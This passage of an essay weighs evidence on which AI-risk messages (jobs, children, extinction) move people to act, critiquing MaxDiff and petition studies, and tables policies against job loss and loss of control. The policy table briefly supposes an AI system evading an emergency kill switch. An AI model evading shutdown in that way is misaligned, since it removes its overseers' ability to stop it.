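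Some of this gap comes from the survey's design. The polling company allowed the petition link only on the final screen, and some people may have lost interest by then. But real campaigns also lose people between agreeing to sign and actually signing.

Most participants had first read a statement by an invented politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among people who read no statement, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions. When 2,991 of the participants took another survey about two months later, the effect on demand for intervention had disappeared.

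### The Seismic message test

Battiston and colleagues didn't test a warning about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, compared messages about jobs and extinction to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On October 20–21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

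Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage over a rating scale is that respondents can't rate every message highly.

Suppose there are only four messages, and 100 people each see all four once and choose the most and least compelling. The simplest score for a message is the number of people who found it most compelling minus the number who found it least compelling.

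| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The scores add up to zero because each person casts one vote for a message and one against. Some message must therefore come last, even if all four would persuade people to protest. The table could look the same whether 60% of readers would act on the jobs message and 50% on the extinction message, or only 0.6% and 0.5%.

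The scores also don't measure how strongly people feel. The ten people who chose the extinction message might spend their weekends campaigning, while the 45 who chose the jobs message might at most sign a petition. In that case, a campaigner looking for volunteers might do better with the extinction message, even though it scored lowest.

In the real test, the theme of jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. The theme of children also did very well, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

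Search data are consistent with the strong result for children. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. The 2023 extinction statement had produced no such rise. Searching is at least an action, but it takes very little effort, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search patterns are volatile.

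### Why the jobs messages did well

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. But their messages about jobs and extinction differed in both subject and concreteness. A reader might prefer a message about jobs because she can picture it, because she thinks job loss is more likely, or because she is already worried about paying rent. To separate these reasons, researchers would also have to test abstract messages about jobs and concrete ones about extinction.

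One of the 18 messages suggests that being concrete isn't enough. In "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," one person describes a harm that a chatbot could cause today. The message scored so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health; the other two messages on that theme averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a bold warning that most people are likely to dismiss. That warning states the worst possible outcome without explaining how it would happen. If it had been tested and scored badly, nobody could have told whether readers disliked the subject or the lack of detail.

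The therapist message also shows how much one sentence can change a theme's score, since each theme has only three. If two messages average zero and the third scores −30, the theme scores −10. Surveying more people would hardly help, because each message already appeared about 3,500 times. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error from sampling is only about 2 points on the simple score above. We can be much less certain that three other messages about extinction would have done as badly.

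Three new messages might well do better now, because the test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face that impressed Engagious's focus groups.

The respondents also didn't have to act on the message they chose. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs would come first if they did. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone like this could choose the jobs message as the most compelling of the four and respond by retraining instead of taking political action.

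It's unclear whether people who worry about society are more likely to act than people who worry about themselves. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call "World Guardians", who often vote and sign petitions but don't consider their own jobs very vulnerable. Another group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", protest much more than average and are acutely worried about their own jobs. The researchers singled out both groups partly because their members were politically active, so neither group is good evidence of what made its members active.

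### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, reports the results. The researchers measured willingness to act after participants read about harms from AI. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

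In both the trial and the Seismic test, extinction moved people to act least, and job loss did better. But in the trial, job loss came far behind the environment, which wasn't among Seismic's six themes. Job loss may have come first in the Seismic test because of the themes it was compared with.

These index scores aren't percentages of people who acted. The quarter who signed is a share of all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others. It is still a much higher rate of real signatures than the 3% that Battiston and colleagues obtained, perhaps because signing was easier or because Britons in 2026 cared more about AI. Social Change Lab warned in the funding proposal for this research, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in an experiment might fail in a real campaign.

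The post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is hardly fair, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. The townspeople could also hope to stop one building, whereas no march in London can stop AI development worldwide. People who object to a data centre's noise and electricity bills may also be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else.

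According to the same post, Seismic found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same Seismic report, describe this concern as steady at around 60%. Neither figure measures how many people would act.

### The case for speaking plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay aimed particularly at people who work in AI policy, argues that those who think AI could kill everyone are more effective when they say so plainly. According to the essay, listeners treat the idea as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat. MaxDiff can't test this because respondents read a sentence on a screen instead of hearing a speaker. Researchers could test it by having the same people deliver the same warning in both ways.

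Campaigners who talk about catastrophe have also had some success. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 members of the British parliament, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. But a politician may already be looking for a cause, and campaigners can spend an hour with a politician, which they can't do with millions of voters.

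Some groups use online video to reach the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about topics like romance novels learned to warn their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Millions of people might watch such videos, but view counts measure only attention, and viewers still need to hear what they could do.

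Choosing a theme because it tests well can also mislead people. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He also argues that people already greatly overestimate the environmental harm of data centres. If he is right, environmental harm may have topped the British index partly because of this misconception. Ng runs a company that teaches people to use AI, so he has an interest in its popularity, but campaigners should take his objection seriously. Those who fear extinction but talk only about water bills may lose their listeners' trust when the listeners learn why they chose that theme.

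### Which policies each worry leads to

The two sides disagree most about what a movement built on jobs would ask for. The Transformer opinion piece *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates may need to win over many more ordinary people to get what they want. A Transformer reader objected that unemployment is a governance problem, not a safety problem, and that extinction would affect everyone. On this view, people who join the movement to save jobs could get everything they ask for without making loss of control less likely.

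The table compares some possible demands. Battiston and colleagues offered their participants the first three, and Engagious tested the next two.

| Policy | Effect on job loss | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps workers find new jobs | Little or none |
| Universal income | Replaces some lost wages | Little or none |
| Tax on firms that use robots | Makes it costlier to replace workers | Might slow the handover of work to AI |
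| Government tests of AI systems for risks | Little or none | Could reveal a dangerous system in time |
| A "kill switch" for emergencies | Little or none | Could stop a system, unless the system can evade it |
| A halt to more capable AI | Might save jobs later but cost some now | Postpones the danger or prevents it |

The robot tax is a partial exception to the reader's objection because anything that keeps people in work, unlike a universal income, would also slow the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

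Trippenbach and colleagues accept that catastrophic risks need their own safeguards, but expect pressure over everyday harms to help produce them. In their example, public anger over the suicides of young chatbot users could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and governments could later apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might only set age limits for chatbots.

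This route is more plausible for harm to children than for job loss. If a chatbot harms a child, the parents want to know why nobody tested it. But a system can pass every safety test and still replace an insurer's whole claims department, and the insurer may be more willing to buy it because it passed. Since harm to children scored nearly as well as job loss in the Seismic test, campaigners who want stricter testing may do better to start with children.

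There is little evidence on which policies people choose after reading about each danger. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three political statements, even the optimistic one, but support for a robot tax was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. This weakly supports the reader's objection, since the tax is aimed at jobs. For the other danger, there is Wilson's small pilot study, in which 56% (about 14 people) of those who read the text comparing humanity to an eight-year-old with a company to run said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI. "Regulation" could refer to many different policies.

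People may not need to fear extinction to support measures against loss of control. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies tested, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites a poll, published by the campaign itself, in which 77% of voters said AI must stay under human control and people must be able to stop it.

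If most people already want a kill switch, campaigners only have to make them care enough about AI to demand one, without convincing them that everyone might die. More familiar worries, about jobs or children, may do that better than extinction, and this is the best argument for leading with them. Campaigners could still mention extinction later in the same message, as Engagious recommends, since warnings about it don't seem to distract people from present harms.

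A policy that protected people from one danger but exposed them to the other would strain the alliance. One political canvasser has pointed out that halting all AI development now would cause a recession, which would divide people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction. Researchers could measure this division by having people read about one of the two dangers and then split 100 points among retraining, safety testing and a halt that would put a million people out of work. If those who had read about jobs gave the halt no points, a movement built on jobs would probably oppose the measure that people who fear extinction want most.
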